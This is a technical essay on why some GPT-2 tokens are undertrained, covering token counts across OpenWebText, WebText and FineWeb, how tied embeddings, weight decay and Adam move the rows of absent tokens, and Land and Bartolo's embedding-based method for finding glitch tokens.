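The census is least reliable for invisible characters. GPT-2 has a token for each of the bytes 0 to 32, numbered 188 to 220. They include the tab (197), newline (198), carriage return (201) and space (220). Most of the others are control characters left over from teleprinters.

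How often carriage returns and tabs occur depends on the software that cleaned the text, and hardly at all on the text's subject. Windows programs usually end a line with a carriage return and a newline, but Python by default replaces the pair with a single newline when it reads a text file. One corpus may therefore contain millions of carriage returns while another, made from the same web pages, has none. Browsers normally display a tab in a web page as a space, so an extractor can replace tabs with spaces without changing how the page looks.

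Lao Mein's result for the null character (byte 0, token 188) is probably an artefact of this kind. Lao Mein found it in even more archives than ".[" and took it for a sort of whitespace. OpenWebText's archives are in the tar format, which fills unused space with null characters. If Lao Mein's program read the archives without first extracting the documents, it counted this padding. The padding would be absent from the training data of a model trained on the documents themselves.

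### What outsiders know about WebText

A token missing from OpenWebText may still have been in WebText. For example, "assetsadobe" is in none of OpenWebText's 20,610 archives, but GPT-2's completions show that it was in WebText.

Radford and colleagues published one relevant count, for the string "<UNK>", which older datasets use in place of unknown words. The string occurs 26 times in WebText's 40 billion bytes. They call it extremely rare and use this to explain why GPT-2 had trouble with those datasets. The count doesn't show whether any one token is rare, because GPT-2's tokenizer splits the string at the angle brackets.

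The other evidence is a sample of 250,000 documents from WebText's test set, which OpenAI released for research on detecting machine-written text. With two smaller sets, the release comes to 260,000 documents, about 3% of the corpus. Gokaslan and colleagues found that every released document had between 40 and 1,024 tokens. WebText must have contained much longer ones, since Radford and colleagues found Kipling's *The Jungle Book* in it. OpenAI therefore either shortened or left out the long documents, where strings from logs and scripts tend to be concentrated.

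The sample is good enough to show that a token is common, but too small to show that it is absent. At 1,024 tokens each, the 260,000 documents would hold at most 266 million tokens. Suppose a token occurs at an average rate *r*, scattered evenly through the corpus. The chance that a sample of *n* tokens contains none is then about

$$P(0) = e^{-rn}$$

The chance that a sample of *n* tokens misses a token with rate *r* falls to 5% when *rn* is 3, which for 266 million tokens means a rate of 11 per billion. A token missing from the sample could therefore still occur 11 times per billion in WebText, about eight times the rate of " practition" in OpenWebText.

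### What FineWeb's filters rule out

Without a token count for FineWeb, its filtering rules are the best guide to what it lacks. The firmest conclusion is that no token containing "{" can occur in it, if the filter worked as Penedo and colleagues describe. That rules out the bracket itself and longer pieces of code such as `:""},{` (47182), which is in 21 archives of OpenWebText. The same applies to FineWeb-Edu, which is a subset of FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu still has plenty of programming text, though. A model trained on it predicted code better than one trained on FineWeb, perhaps because programming tutorials look educational and many languages can do without the bracket.

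The "javascript" rule was meant to remove notices that ask visitors to turn JavaScript on, but it deletes every line that contains the word. If it ignores capitals, as seems likely, then " JavaScript" should be missing from FineWeb, even though the word is common in text about the web. A FineWeb replica could then have an undertrained token that looks ordinary and is well trained in OpenAI's GPT-2.

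From the filtering rules, we can at best estimate how likely the famous glitch tokens are to remain. Kerbal Space Program save files group their fields in curly brackets, so " guiActiveUnfocused" and its neighbours can remain only where someone mentions a field name in ordinary text. The rules on repetition or word length should remove the long runs of "ÃÂ".

It is harder to predict whether usernames are in FineWeb. A counting thread consists mostly of names and numbers, so the rule on short lines would probably exclude it. FineWeb does contain other forum pages, and the first document in the sample that Thomas downloaded is a forum post about a soap opera that includes the poster's name and the time of posting. If " TheNitromeFan" wrote ordinary comments on a page that Common Crawl saved, the name may well be in FineWeb. It is less likely to be in FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues found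 that their FineWeb model predicted text from Reddit better than their FineWeb-Edu model did, which suggests that the classifier removed much of this kind of writing.

Merge fragments such as " practition" should depend least on the filters, since no rule targets misspellings.

Counting how often each token occurs would be better than inferring which tokens are rare, and it would be quick. Thomas ran GPT-2's tokenizer over a sample of 14,868,862 FineWeb documents to measure their lengths, which took just over three minutes on a home computer. The sample contains 10,336,315,397 tokens, about as many as the FineWeb replicas typically train on.

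### From rate to exposures

A model's exposures to a token depend on how common the token is in the corpus and on how much of the corpus the model trains on:

$$\text{exposures} = \text{rate} \times \text{corpus size} \times \text{epochs}$$

In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, a token that occurs once per billion appears 10 times in one epoch (a full pass through the corpus) and 420 times in 42 epochs. submarat's replica was trained for one epoch on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Thomas reports 42 epochs as a rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-2, but warns that the numbers are shaky.

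The estimate starts from Thomas's total of 419 billion training tokens, which is 800,000 steps of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each. The number of steps comes from *Pretraining a 124-M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model*, an article about another attempt to reproduce GPT-2, but the article gives no source for it. Thomas divides the total by 10 billion, the number of tokens in WebText's 40 GB assuming four bytes per token.

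The article itself puts the same 800,000 steps at about 60 epochs. Its count is based on OpenWebText split into just under 7 million sequences of 1,024 tokens, and 800,000 steps of 512 sequences go through those about 59 times. OpenWebText, which is also 40 GB, has 9.04 billion tokens in the usual preparation, which would give 46 epochs. These differences don't affect an estimate that starts from a token's rate of occurrence, because corpus size times epochs is the total number of training tokens. The 800,000 steps are the doubtful part. If GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, the lower guess, it made only about 10 passes, and the token in the example got 100 exposures.

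The fragment " practition" is a good test case because its occurrences are scattered. It appears 13 times in OpenWebText, or 1.4 times per billion tokens. The table applies this rate to every corpus, which is a plausible assumption for a misspelling.

| Model | Training tokens | Exposures to " practition" |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas's first models | 3.2 billion | 5 |
| submarat's replica | 10 billion | 14 |
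| OpenAI's GPT-2, low guess | 100 billion | 140 |
| Stanford's replicas | 210 billion (estimate) | 300 |
| nanoGPT, 600,000 steps | 295 billion | 420 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, high guess | 419 billion | 600 |

The exposures differ by a factor of more than 100, even though we assume the corpus is nearly the same. The same arithmetic weakens any conclusion drawn from OpenAI's sample of WebText. A token that occurs 11 times per billion could be missing from the sample and still have appeared more than 4,000 times in GPT-2's training, using the high guess for the total number of training tokens.

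### When the average misleads

All these figures are averages, and they are reliable only for tokens spread thinly over many documents. Suppose a token occurs 15,000 times in FineWeb, or once per billion tokens. A sample of 10 billion tokens then contains it 10 times on average. If each occurrence is in a different document, nearly every sample will contain roughly that number, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 20,000.

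Now suppose that the 15,000 occurrences are in five documents with 3,000 each, much like the ComputerCraft script. A sample will still contain 10 occurrences on average, but about 299 samples in 300 will contain none, and the remaining one will contain 3,000 or more. Two people who train on different random samples of FineWeb could therefore end up with different untrained tokens, even if they use the same filters.

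WebText and OpenWebText can differ in the same way. Without that one archive, OpenWebText would have 32 occurrences of "@#&" instead of 3,331. If WebText lacks the script, a count from OpenWebText overstates how often the token appeared in GPT-2's training data by a factor of about 100.

Repeating a corpus increases a model's exposure only to tokens that already appear in it. Thomas trained one model on 6.4 billion tokens of FineWeb without repetition and another on 3.2 billion tokens seen twice. Their average losses on test text (a measure of prediction error) were almost identical, at 3.325 and 3.326. A token that occurs about once per billion, scattered independently through the text, would average 6.4 exposures in both models, but the chance that it never appears is 0.2% for the first and 4% for the second. The second model should therefore have many more untrained tokens of this kind.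 The test loss doesn't reflect this difference because such tokens are just as rare in the test text.

Some training programs cut every document to GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, while others join the documents end to end and use everything. Thomas calculated that cutting would remove 29% of the tokens in the FineWeb sample, all from the longest 16% of documents. It would most affect tokens from logs, scripts and garbled pages. For example, the archive.org page with 200,000 "ÃÂ" characters would become about 3,100 tokens of 64 characters each, and only the first third would be used in training.

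## What happens in training to the embedding of a token that never appears?

Because GPT-2 uses one table for input and output embeddings, training keeps changing a token's embedding even if the token never appears in the text. Each change makes the token less probable, and all absent tokens move in nearly the same direction. In an untied model, which has separate input and output tables, only the output embedding changes this way, and the input embedding gets no training.

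### How a wrong answer moves its own row

Training lowers the loss, or prediction error. At one position, where the correct token is *t*, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_t$$

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every parameter a small step the other way. Differentiating the loss by the logit *z<sub>i</sub>* gives *p<sub>i</sub>* from the first term and, for the correct token only, −1 from the second. Since *z<sub>i</sub>* = *h* · *u<sub>i</sub>*, the chain rule then multiplies this by *h*:

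$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A step against this gradient moves the correct token's row towards *h* and moves every other row away from *h*, in proportion to the probability the model gave that row's token. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) derives the same formula and credits it to Biś and colleagues, who in 2021 named the shared push on the incorrect tokens' rows the "common enemy effect".

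A token that never appears is always a wrong answer. Over a batch of *N* positions, with learning rate *η*, its row changes as follows:

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{i,n}\, h_n$$

So the row moves away from a weighted average of the model's final hidden states. The push fades as *p<sub>i</sub>* falls, but it never stops, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. To see how fast it fades, suppose that *h* is the same everywhere and that the sum in the softmax stays constant. Each step then lowers the logit by *ηp*|*h*|², and after *τ* steps

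$$\frac{1}{p_\tau} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + \eta\,|h|^2\,\tau$$

Each halving of the probability takes twice as many steps as the one before.

An experiment in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) allows a rough check of the formula. Kar trained a small language model with 4,096 vocabulary entries, half of which never occurred in the data. With Kar's SGD settings and 20,000 steps, the formula predicts a probability of about 1 in 260,000 for an absent token. The measured value was typically 1 in 730,000, lower by a factor of about three, which is reasonably close for such a crude formula.

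The formula also explains why absent tokens move together. They are pushed by the same hidden states, and only the weights *p<sub>i,n</sub>* differ. At the start of training all logits are near zero, so these weights are nearly equal too. Later, wherever one absent token has a higher logit than another, it also has a higher probability and gets a stronger push. For two absent tokens *i* and *k*, and small SGD steps, this gives

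$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\,|u_i - u_k|^2 = -\frac{2\eta}{N}\sum_n (p_{i,n}-p_{k,n})(z_{i,n}-z_{k,n}) \le 0$$

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so the distance between two absent rows can shrink but never grow.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and each token's embedding row has two numbers. A and B appear equally often in the training text, and C never appears. The hidden state is always (2, 1) when the next token is A and (2, −1) when it is B, although in a real model the hidden states also change during training. All rows start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.3.

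| Steps | Row of A | Row of B | Row of C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 33% |
| 1 | (0.10, 0.15) | (0.10, −0.15) | (−0.20, 0) | 21% |
| 2 | (0.16, 0.28) | (0.16, −0.28) | (−0.33, 0) | 15% |
| 3 | (0.21, 0.40) | (0.21, −0.40) | (−0.42, 0) | 12% |

The average hidden state is (2, 0), and C moves in the opposite direction, in shrinking steps of 0.20, 0.13 and 0.09. C never moves along the second coordinate, which distinguishes A from B, because the pushes from the two contexts cancel. A fourth token D that was also absent and started at zero would always have the same embedding as C. If D started at (0, 0.1) instead, it would drift left alongside C and keep most of that offset.

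The three rows add up to zero in every line of the table because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradients of all the rows therefore add up to zero, so SGD leaves the centroid (the average of all embeddings) where it started.

### One table or two

The model uses a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. In an untied model, the input embedding of a token that never appears therefore has a gradient of exactly zero throughout training, and it stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. The token's output embedding still changes, moving away from the hidden states.

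GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so the same row represents a token as input and as output, and normally gets gradients from both uses. The row of a token that never appears gets gradients only from the output side, where training makes the token less probable. If someone later types the token into a prompt, GPT-2's input is a vector shaped by that training alone.

Common tokens show a milder form of this. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first 1,000 steps of training a tied version of OLMo-1B, an open language model, about 70% of the gradient signal on the shared table came from the output side. The paper also compared finished tied and untied models. After the best linear mapping between the tables, the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output table but only 0.53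 with its input table. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.) The two OLMo models had trained on different versions of the dataset, which may account for part of the gap.

To test the cause, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input-side gradients by five. The shared table became slightly more like an input table (0.216 to 0.222) and slightly less like an output table (0.384 to 0.369). These shifts are small and come from one run per setting, but they go in the expected direction. Multiplying the gradients has no effect on an absent token, because its input-side gradient is zero.

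An older result also suggests that tying the input and output embeddings works poorly for rare words. Welch, Mihalcea and Kummerfeld (2020), in *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation*, tried every workable combination of tying, freezing and pretraining the embeddings of an LSTM, an earlier type of language model. When they kept rare words in the data instead of replacing them with a placeholder, the three best combinations were all untied. But all three also used pretrained input embeddings, so the rare words started with useful vectors, unlike GPT-2's absent tokens.

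The derivation suggests two reasons why a tied model might fail to repeat an absent token. On the input side, the rows of absent tokens share one large component and otherwise differ mainly in their random starting values, which the model never learned to respond to. On the output side, the model has to produce a hidden state that gives the absent token the highest logit, which no training example required.

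*a mechanistic explanation for solidgoldmagikarp like tokens*, a forum post, found tokens that a model cannot produce at zero temperature (always picking the most probable token), whatever its final hidden state. This happens when a token's embedding row lies inside the cloud formed by the other rows, because in every direction some other row extends further and gets a higher logit. The post also describes tokens that are hard but possible to produce. If the hidden state points straight along such a token's row, another token gets a higher logit, so the hidden state has to point slightly to one side.

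### Nanda's account and the final LayerNorm

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave much the same explanation in a 2023 comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's post, arguing that GPT-2's strange tokens get plenty of gradient from the output side and none from the input side, so tying makes their input vectors strange. Nanda doubted that findings about GPT-2's embeddings would carry over to GPT-3, having heard from someone who worked on GPT-3 that its embeddings are untied. Nanda also counted 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never occur in OpenWebText. In a replica trained on that corpus, the derivation above applies exactly to those 99 rows.

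Nanda's central claim is right. A token that never appears gets exactly zero gradient from the input side, so its whole gradient comes from the output side. Nanda also says that the output side drives these tokens' logits close to zero, which doesn't fit, because the gradient keeps lowering each logit relative to the others for as long as training lasts. Elsewhere in the same comment, Nanda correctly says that the logits become large and negative.

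Nanda also suggested that the clustering Rumbelow and Watkins saw was an artefact of how GPT-2 was trained. This is less convincing, because they also found strange tokens near the centroid in GPT-J, which does not tie its input and output embeddings. Even without tying, an untrained input row would end up near the centroid if it stayed short while the trained rows spread out around it. Tying does not guarantee that result either, since the strange tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL are unusually far from the centroid.

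Nanda's account also gives a role to the final LayerNorm, the operation that GPT-2 applies just before computing the logits. It rescales the internal vector to a standard size, giving *x̂*, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor *γ* and adds a learned vector *β*. The hidden state is therefore *h* = *γ* ⊙ *x̂* + *β*, where ⊙ means coordinate by coordinate, and the logit splits into two parts:

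$$z_i = \hat{x} \cdot (\gamma \odot u_i) + \beta \cdot u_i$$

The second part doesn't depend on the text. GPT-2 has no separate bias for each token, but *β* · *u<sub>i</sub>* acts as one. McCormick (2025), drawing on a notebook by Nanda, reports that this bias is most positive for frequent words such as "the" and "and", and most negative for many word fragments and for very rare tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp".

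This follows from the derivation. Training moves an absent row away from the average of *h*. Every *h* contains *β* in full, while the varying parts of *x̂* largely cancel out in the average, so the row acquires a component pointing against *β*. Training also moves *β* towards the rows of correct tokens and away from the rows of wrong ones, which makes the bias of an absent token more negative still. Land and Bartolo similarly describe a constant vector that the model's internal state shares with certain output embeddings and that makes very negative logits easy to produce.

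Nanda plotted each token's bias against its frequency in OpenWebText and found two groups among the rarest tokens. Some had very short rows and a strongly negative bias, while others had long rows and a weaker bias. (Nanda measured length from the centroid.) Both groups fit the formula. The bias is a product of *β* and the row, so a short row can have a strongly negative bias only if it points almost directly opposite to *β*. A long row can get part of its low logit from *x̂*, provided *x̂* has a component that hardly changes from one text to the next. The gradient doesn't determine which tokens fall into each group.

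Some replicas have no *β*. nanoGPT's training script omits bias terms by default, including those in LayerNorm. Such a model can still suppress absent tokens, but only through the constant component of *x̂*.

LayerNorm also makes the tying slightly incomplete, because the input side uses the row *u<sub>i</sub>* unchanged, while the output side first rescales it by *γ*. Nanda found that the lengths of the two versions agree well for ordinary tokens but not for rare ones. This is probably because an ordinary row spreads over many coordinates, so the factors in *γ* average out, whereas an absent row is concentrated along one direction, so the change in its length depends on how *γ* affects that direction.

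### Starting values and weight decay

Training code for GPT-2 usually draws each initial embedding value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. A row of 768 such values has a length of about 0.02 × √768 = 0.55. With PyTorch's default for embedding tables, the standard deviation is 1 and the length is about 28. In an untied model without weight decay, a token that never appears keeps its initial input vector throughout training.

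In a tied model the starting value competes with the shared push. Random vectors in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if the shared push has length *s*, the cosine similarity of two absent rows is about

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 0.55^2}$$

This gives 0.77 for a push of length 1 and 0.93 for a push of length 2. The embeddings of absent tokens become more alike as training continues.

Weight decay keeps parameters from growing too large by multiplying them at every step by 1 − *ηλ*, which is slightly less than 1, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* sets the strength of the decay. In an untied model, only weight decay changes an absent token's input row. Suppose the decay is 0.1 and the learning rate peaks at 0.0006 and falls to a tenth of that, averaging about 0.00033. After 20,000 steps, roughly what a FineWeb replica gets, the row still has about 52% of its starting length. After nanoGPT's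 600,000 steps, it has less than a hundred-millionth. A short untied input row is therefore a clear sign of an absent token only after a long run.

The result also depends on which rows the training code applies the decay to. The developers of several untied models told Land and Bartolo how they had applied it.

| Model | Weight decay on input embeddings | Rows of absent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-NeoX | only on rows used in the forward pass | short but not near zero |
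| OLMo v1 | none | stay at their starting values |
| OLMo v1.7 | on all rows | near zero |

In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, weight decay skips the embedding of any token missing from the current batch, so the embedding of a token that never appears doesn't shrink. The embedding of a very rare token shrinks a little each time the token appears. These models don't have GPT-2's vocabulary, but anyone training a replica with separate input and output embeddings must also choose whether to decay the embeddings of missing tokens. Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic experiments on this choice in recent language models.

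Weight decay works differently in a tied model, because the output side uses every row at every step. The decay gradually erases each row's random starting value, while the push away from the hidden states keeps renewing the component that the rows share. The rows of absent tokens should therefore become more alike with decay than without it. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training code, so nobody outside the company knows whether it applied decay to the embeddings. Nanda believed that models of this kind are usually trained without it.

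### What Adam changes

Replicas of GPT-2 are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides each update by the square root of that average. Parameters with small gradients therefore take much larger steps than they would under SGD. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that, for embeddings, this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam multiplies the rarer token's gradients by a factor about 100 times larger.

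As a result, the updates to the rows no longer sum to zero. In the toy example, Adam's first step moves every coordinate that has a gradient by the full learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, A moves to (0.1, 0.1), B to (0.1, −0.1) and C to (−0.1, 0). These add up to (0.1, 0), so the centroid moves to the right, because two of the three tokens were correct answers. In a real vocabulary, nearly every token is a wrong answer at any given position, so the centroid moves the other way, along with the absent tokens.

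Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this shift in their own tied replicas of GPT-2, trained on OpenWebText without weight decay on the embeddings. They compared ordinary Adam with their variant, Coupled Adam, which divides the updates of all embeddings by the same average. The table shows results for the smallest models, averaged over three seeds.

| Training tokens | Length of centroid, Adam | As share of average row length | Length of centroid, Coupled Adam |
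|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.10 | 67% | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 1.58 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 20 billion | 2.14 | 82% | 0.11 |

With ordinary Adam, a component common to all the embedding rows comes to account for most of a typical row's length, and its share grows with training. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings with SGD, the centroid of the rows stayed within 0.01 of the origin, much as the theory predicts. Their analysis leaves out the input-side gradients, which is exact for tokens that never appear in training but only an approximation for common tokens.

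Switching from Adam to Coupled Adam reversed the relation between a token's frequency and the length of its row in these small models. With Adam, the correlation was between −0.54 and −0.66, so frequent tokens tended to have shorter rows. With Coupled Adam, it was between 0.77 and 0.87. A short row may therefore indicate a rare token in one replica and a common one in another, even if both were trained on the same text.

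Finished models vary just as widely. According to a comment on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, the average cosine similarity between two random embeddings is 0.225 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 0.960 in GPT-Neo 125M, EleutherAI's model of the same size. If all rows were equally long, the centroid would be about 47% as long as a row in GPT-2 small (the square root of 0.225) and 98% as long in GPT-Neo. OpenAI's model thus has a smaller shared shift than any of the replicas in the table, although it probably trained for longer. Weight decay on the embeddings or a different optimiser setting could explain this.

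In an untied model without weight decay, adding the same vector to every output row is harmless, because it changes all logits equally and leaves the softmax output the same. In a tied model, it also changes every input embedding.

Adam also drives absent tokens to far lower probabilities. Under SGD the push weakens as the probability falls, but Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which have weakened too, so the steps stay about the same length. Kar proves this for sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, in a model that consists only of one bias per token. There an absent token's logit falls by exactly the learning rate at every step. Adam itself includes a small constant in the divisor, usually 0.00000001, which weakens the effect once the gradients are smaller than that. In Kar's small language model, the optimisers gave these results after 20,000 steps:

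| Optimiser | Typical probability of an absent token |
|---|---|
| Coupled Adam | 1 in 540,000 |
| SGD | 1 in 730,000 |
| AdamW, weight decay 0.1 | 1 in 800 million |
| Adam, long memory | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| Adam, short memory | 1 in 790 billion |

"Memory" here means roughly how many recent steps the running average of squared gradients covers, which is about 20 for the short setting (*β*<sub>2</sub> = 0.95) and 1,000 for the long one (*β*<sub>2</sub> = 0.999). The AdamW run used the short setting, as do many GPT-2 replicas, including those of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk.

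Tokens that appear occasionally are also affected. When a rare token appears, it produces one large gradient, which increases the divisor just when the row should move up. By the time the divisor has shrunk again, only the small downward pushes remain. Kar shows that the token then settles at a probability below its true frequency, and that the bias becomes large if the token appears less than once per memory span. In the small language model, tokens that rare typically got about 7% of the probability that their frequency warranted. With the long memory, the bias almost disappeared.

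For a replica with about 524,000 tokens per step, the short memory covers 10.5 million tokens. The bias would then become large for tokens that occur fewer than about 860 times in OpenWebText. With the long memory, the threshold would be about 17 occurrences. The token " practition" occurs 13 times, which is below both thresholds. However, Kar's experiments are tiny, and Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models. The constant in the divisor should also partly protect the rarest tokens from this bias.

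On the input side of an untied model, Adam increases the effect of each exposure. With the short memory and otherwise usual settings, one isolated exposure moves each coordinate by up to about 5.8 times the learning rate in total, however small the gradient, as long as it is well above that constant. At an average learning rate of 0.00033, this is 0.0019, about a tenth of a typical starting value of 0.02. About ten exposures that all push the same way could therefore move the row by its own starting length. The estimated five exposures for " practition" in Thomas's first models could move it by at most half that length.

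## How can undertrained tokens be found from a model's embeddings?

Undertrained tokens tend to have unusual embeddings, so a short program can list the likely ones without running the model or reading its training text. In a tied model such as GPT-2, their embeddings point in nearly the same direction, because training pushes them all away from the same hidden states. In an untied model, their input embeddings usually have small norms. The program only ranks the tokens, so confirming that one is undertrained requires prompting the model and checking whether it can produce the token.

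### Three indicators

An indicator is a number that ranks tokens by how undertrained they appear, using only the model's weights. Write *e<sub>i</sub>* for the input embedding of token *i* and *u<sub>i</sub>* for its output embedding, which in GPT-2 are the same row. The simplest indicator is the norm, or length, of the input embedding:

$$N_i = |e_i|$$

Another is the distance from the centroid *c*, the average of all *V* embeddings:

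$$D_i = |e_i - c|, \qquad c = \frac{1}{V}\sum_j e_j$$

The remaining one needs reference rows, meaning embeddings of tokens that certainly never occurred in training. Their average is *r*, and the indicator is the cosine distance between *r* and each output embedding:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot r}{|u_i|\,|r|}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} u_j$$

Here *R* is the set of reference rows. The result is 0 for a row that points the same way as *r*, 1 for a perpendicular row and 2 for an opposite one. In all three cases, a low value is supposed to mean an undertrained token.

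| Indicator | Untied model | Tied model |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of input embedding | good after a long run with weight decay on every row | unreliable |
| Distance from centroid | picked out odd tokens in GPT-J | odd tokens can be at either extreme |
| Cosine distance from reference rows | good | best choice |

Land and Bartolo use the norm for untied models and the cosine distance for tied ones. They prefer the norm where it works because it needs no reference rows and may be more sensitive.

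### Why the smallest norms were the wrong place to look

Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same strange tokens next to their cluster centres. Many of these tokens turned out to be among the closest to the centroid of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the smallest norms in the embedding table.

An absent token's embedding row need not be short in GPT-2, because the model ties its input and output embeddings. Expecting a short row would have been reasonable for an untied model with weight decay. In the three-token example from the previous section, the absent token C has the longest row after one training step (0.20, against 0.18 for A and B) but the shortest after three (0.42, against 0.45). Its direction is a much better clue, since the cosine distance between C and either trained token is 1.46 after three steps.

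The centroid works better in GPT-J, which is untied, and some algebra suggests why. The squared distance of a row from the centroid is

$$|e_i - c|^2 = |e_i|^2 - 2\,e_i \cdot c + |c|^2$$

For a row close to zero, only the last term matters, so all such rows are about |*c*| away from the centroid. They are the nearest rows of all if the trained rows are spread more widely than that. Rumbelow and Watkins published GPT-J's distances, and the closest tokens are indeed almost level:

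| Token | Distance from GPT-J's centroid |
|---|---|
| " attRot" (35207) | 0.0618 |
| single byte (125) | 0.0626 |
| "EStreamFrame" (43177) | 0.0626 |
| single byte (186) | 0.0626 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43453) | 0.0628 |
| "PsyNetMessage" (28666) | 0.0629 |
| single byte (177) | 0.0630 |

The three single-byte tokens stand for bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, so GPT-J can't have trained on them if its text was properly encoded. The input embedding of " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies among theirs, which is good evidence that it got hardly any training either.

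The same method fails in GPT-2 XL, where the odd tokens lie far from the centroid and so fall toward the end of a list sorted from closest to farthest. In a tied model, the distance between the centroid and the row of a token absent from training depends on how far training has moved that row compared with all the others, which can differ between two sizes of the same model.

### From a ranking to a confirmed token

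Land and Bartolo's procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the tokens that a text prompt can't test.
2. Rank the rest by the indicator that suits the model.
3. Take the 2% that look least trained and try to make the model produce each one.
4. Confirm a token if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

Step 1 removes two kinds of token. The first kind is unreachable tokens, which the tokenizer never produces. To find them, Land and Bartolo convert each token to text and check whether tokenizing that text returns the same token. The second kind is tokens that hold only part of a character. UTF-8 stores "é" as two bytes and most Chinese characters as three, and GPT-2 has tokens for some of the pieces, which aren't valid text by themselves. Many of these may be undertrained, but the procedure can't confirm it. The published counts therefore leave out the bytes that are known to be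 untrained.

Step 3 uses three prompts written for models without chat training, such as GPT-2. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives 19 examples with the token as both input and output, and stops before the twentieth output. The second is a dialogue in which an assistant explains words and always begins its answer with the word being explained. The third is the token repeated over and over. An ordinary token should be a very probable continuation of each prompt.

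After each prompt the model generates three tokens, always picking the most probable one. Land and Bartolo record the probability of the target at each of these positions and keep the highest value:

$$P_i = \max_{k,\,j}\; p_{k,j}(i)$$

Here *k* is the prompt and *j* the position. The test covers three positions because a model may put a space or quotation mark first. It confirms only the worst cases, since a single probability of 2% for any prompt and position is enough for a token to pass, even if the model would nearly always write something else. A token that passes can therefore still cause trouble.

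### How well the ranking works

Land and Bartolo could check their method properly on OLMo v1.7, an open model with 7 billion parameters, because its developers gave them each token's count in the training data. The indicators correlated strongly with these counts over ten orders of magnitude, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

They then ran the prompts on OLMo's whole vocabulary to find out what the 2% limit misses.

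| Tokens tested | Number | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% by input norm | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All testable tokens | 49,575 | 191 | 0.4% |

The top 2% contained 175 of the 191 confirmed tokens, or 92%. The other 16 were among the remaining 48,600 or so tokens, about one in 3,000, so the chance of confirming a token was more than 500 times higher inside the top 2% than outside it. But 82% of the tokens in the top 2% passed the prompts, so a high rank is a reason to test a token but not enough to call it a glitch token.

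OLMo v1.7 is an easy case for the norm because it is untied and its developers applied weight decay to every embedding. The evidence for tied models comes from comparing several indicators. Land and Bartolo noticed that all the rows in Google's Gemma models are very similar and worried that this might hide the undertrained ones. So they also tried the cosine distance after subtracting the centroid from every row, and after removing the first principal component, the direction in which the rows vary most. They also tried the straight-line distance from *r*. The table gives the number of confirmed tokens for each indicator.

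| Model | Cosine distance | Centroid subtracted | Main direction removed | Straight-line distance | Input norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (tied) | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | not applicable |
| Gemma 2B (tied) | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 | not applicable |
| OLMo v1.7 (untied) | 177 | 178 | 177 | 179 | 175 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (untied) | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 | 53 |

In GPT-2 Medium, all four versions give the same total. Only 49 of the 999 candidates failed the prompts, so the undertrained tokens probably rank in the top 2% whichever version is used. In Gemma 2B, more than half of the 5,117 candidates failed. The 2% cutoff falls in the middle of that model's undertrained tokens, so small changes in the ranking affect which ones get tested.

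The four versions each found 49 tokens in GPT-2, which is encouraging, but they may not have found the same ones. Land and Bartolo report the test of the whole vocabulary only for OLMo, so we don't know how many tokens the 2% limit missed in GPT-2 Medium.

Subtracting the centroid could matter more in a replica than it did in OpenAI's model. Adam can give all the embedding rows of a tied model a large shared component, as it did in the replicas of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk. If we add (−5, 0) to every row of the three-token example, the cosine distance between C and the trained tokens drops from 1.46 to 0.0035. C is still distinct, but the distances make all the tokens look alike. Subtracting the centroid takes one line of code and restores the original values exactly.

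### Reference rows for a GPT-2 replica

Land and Bartolo say the main limitation of their method for tied models is that it needs reference rows, which someone has to pick by hand. This is easy with GPT-2's vocabulary because UTF-8 never uses the byte values 192, 193 and 245 to 255. GPT-2 numbers the bytes from 174 upwards in order, so the token number is the byte value minus 68. The reference rows are therefore those of the thirteen tokens 124, 125 and 177 to 187.

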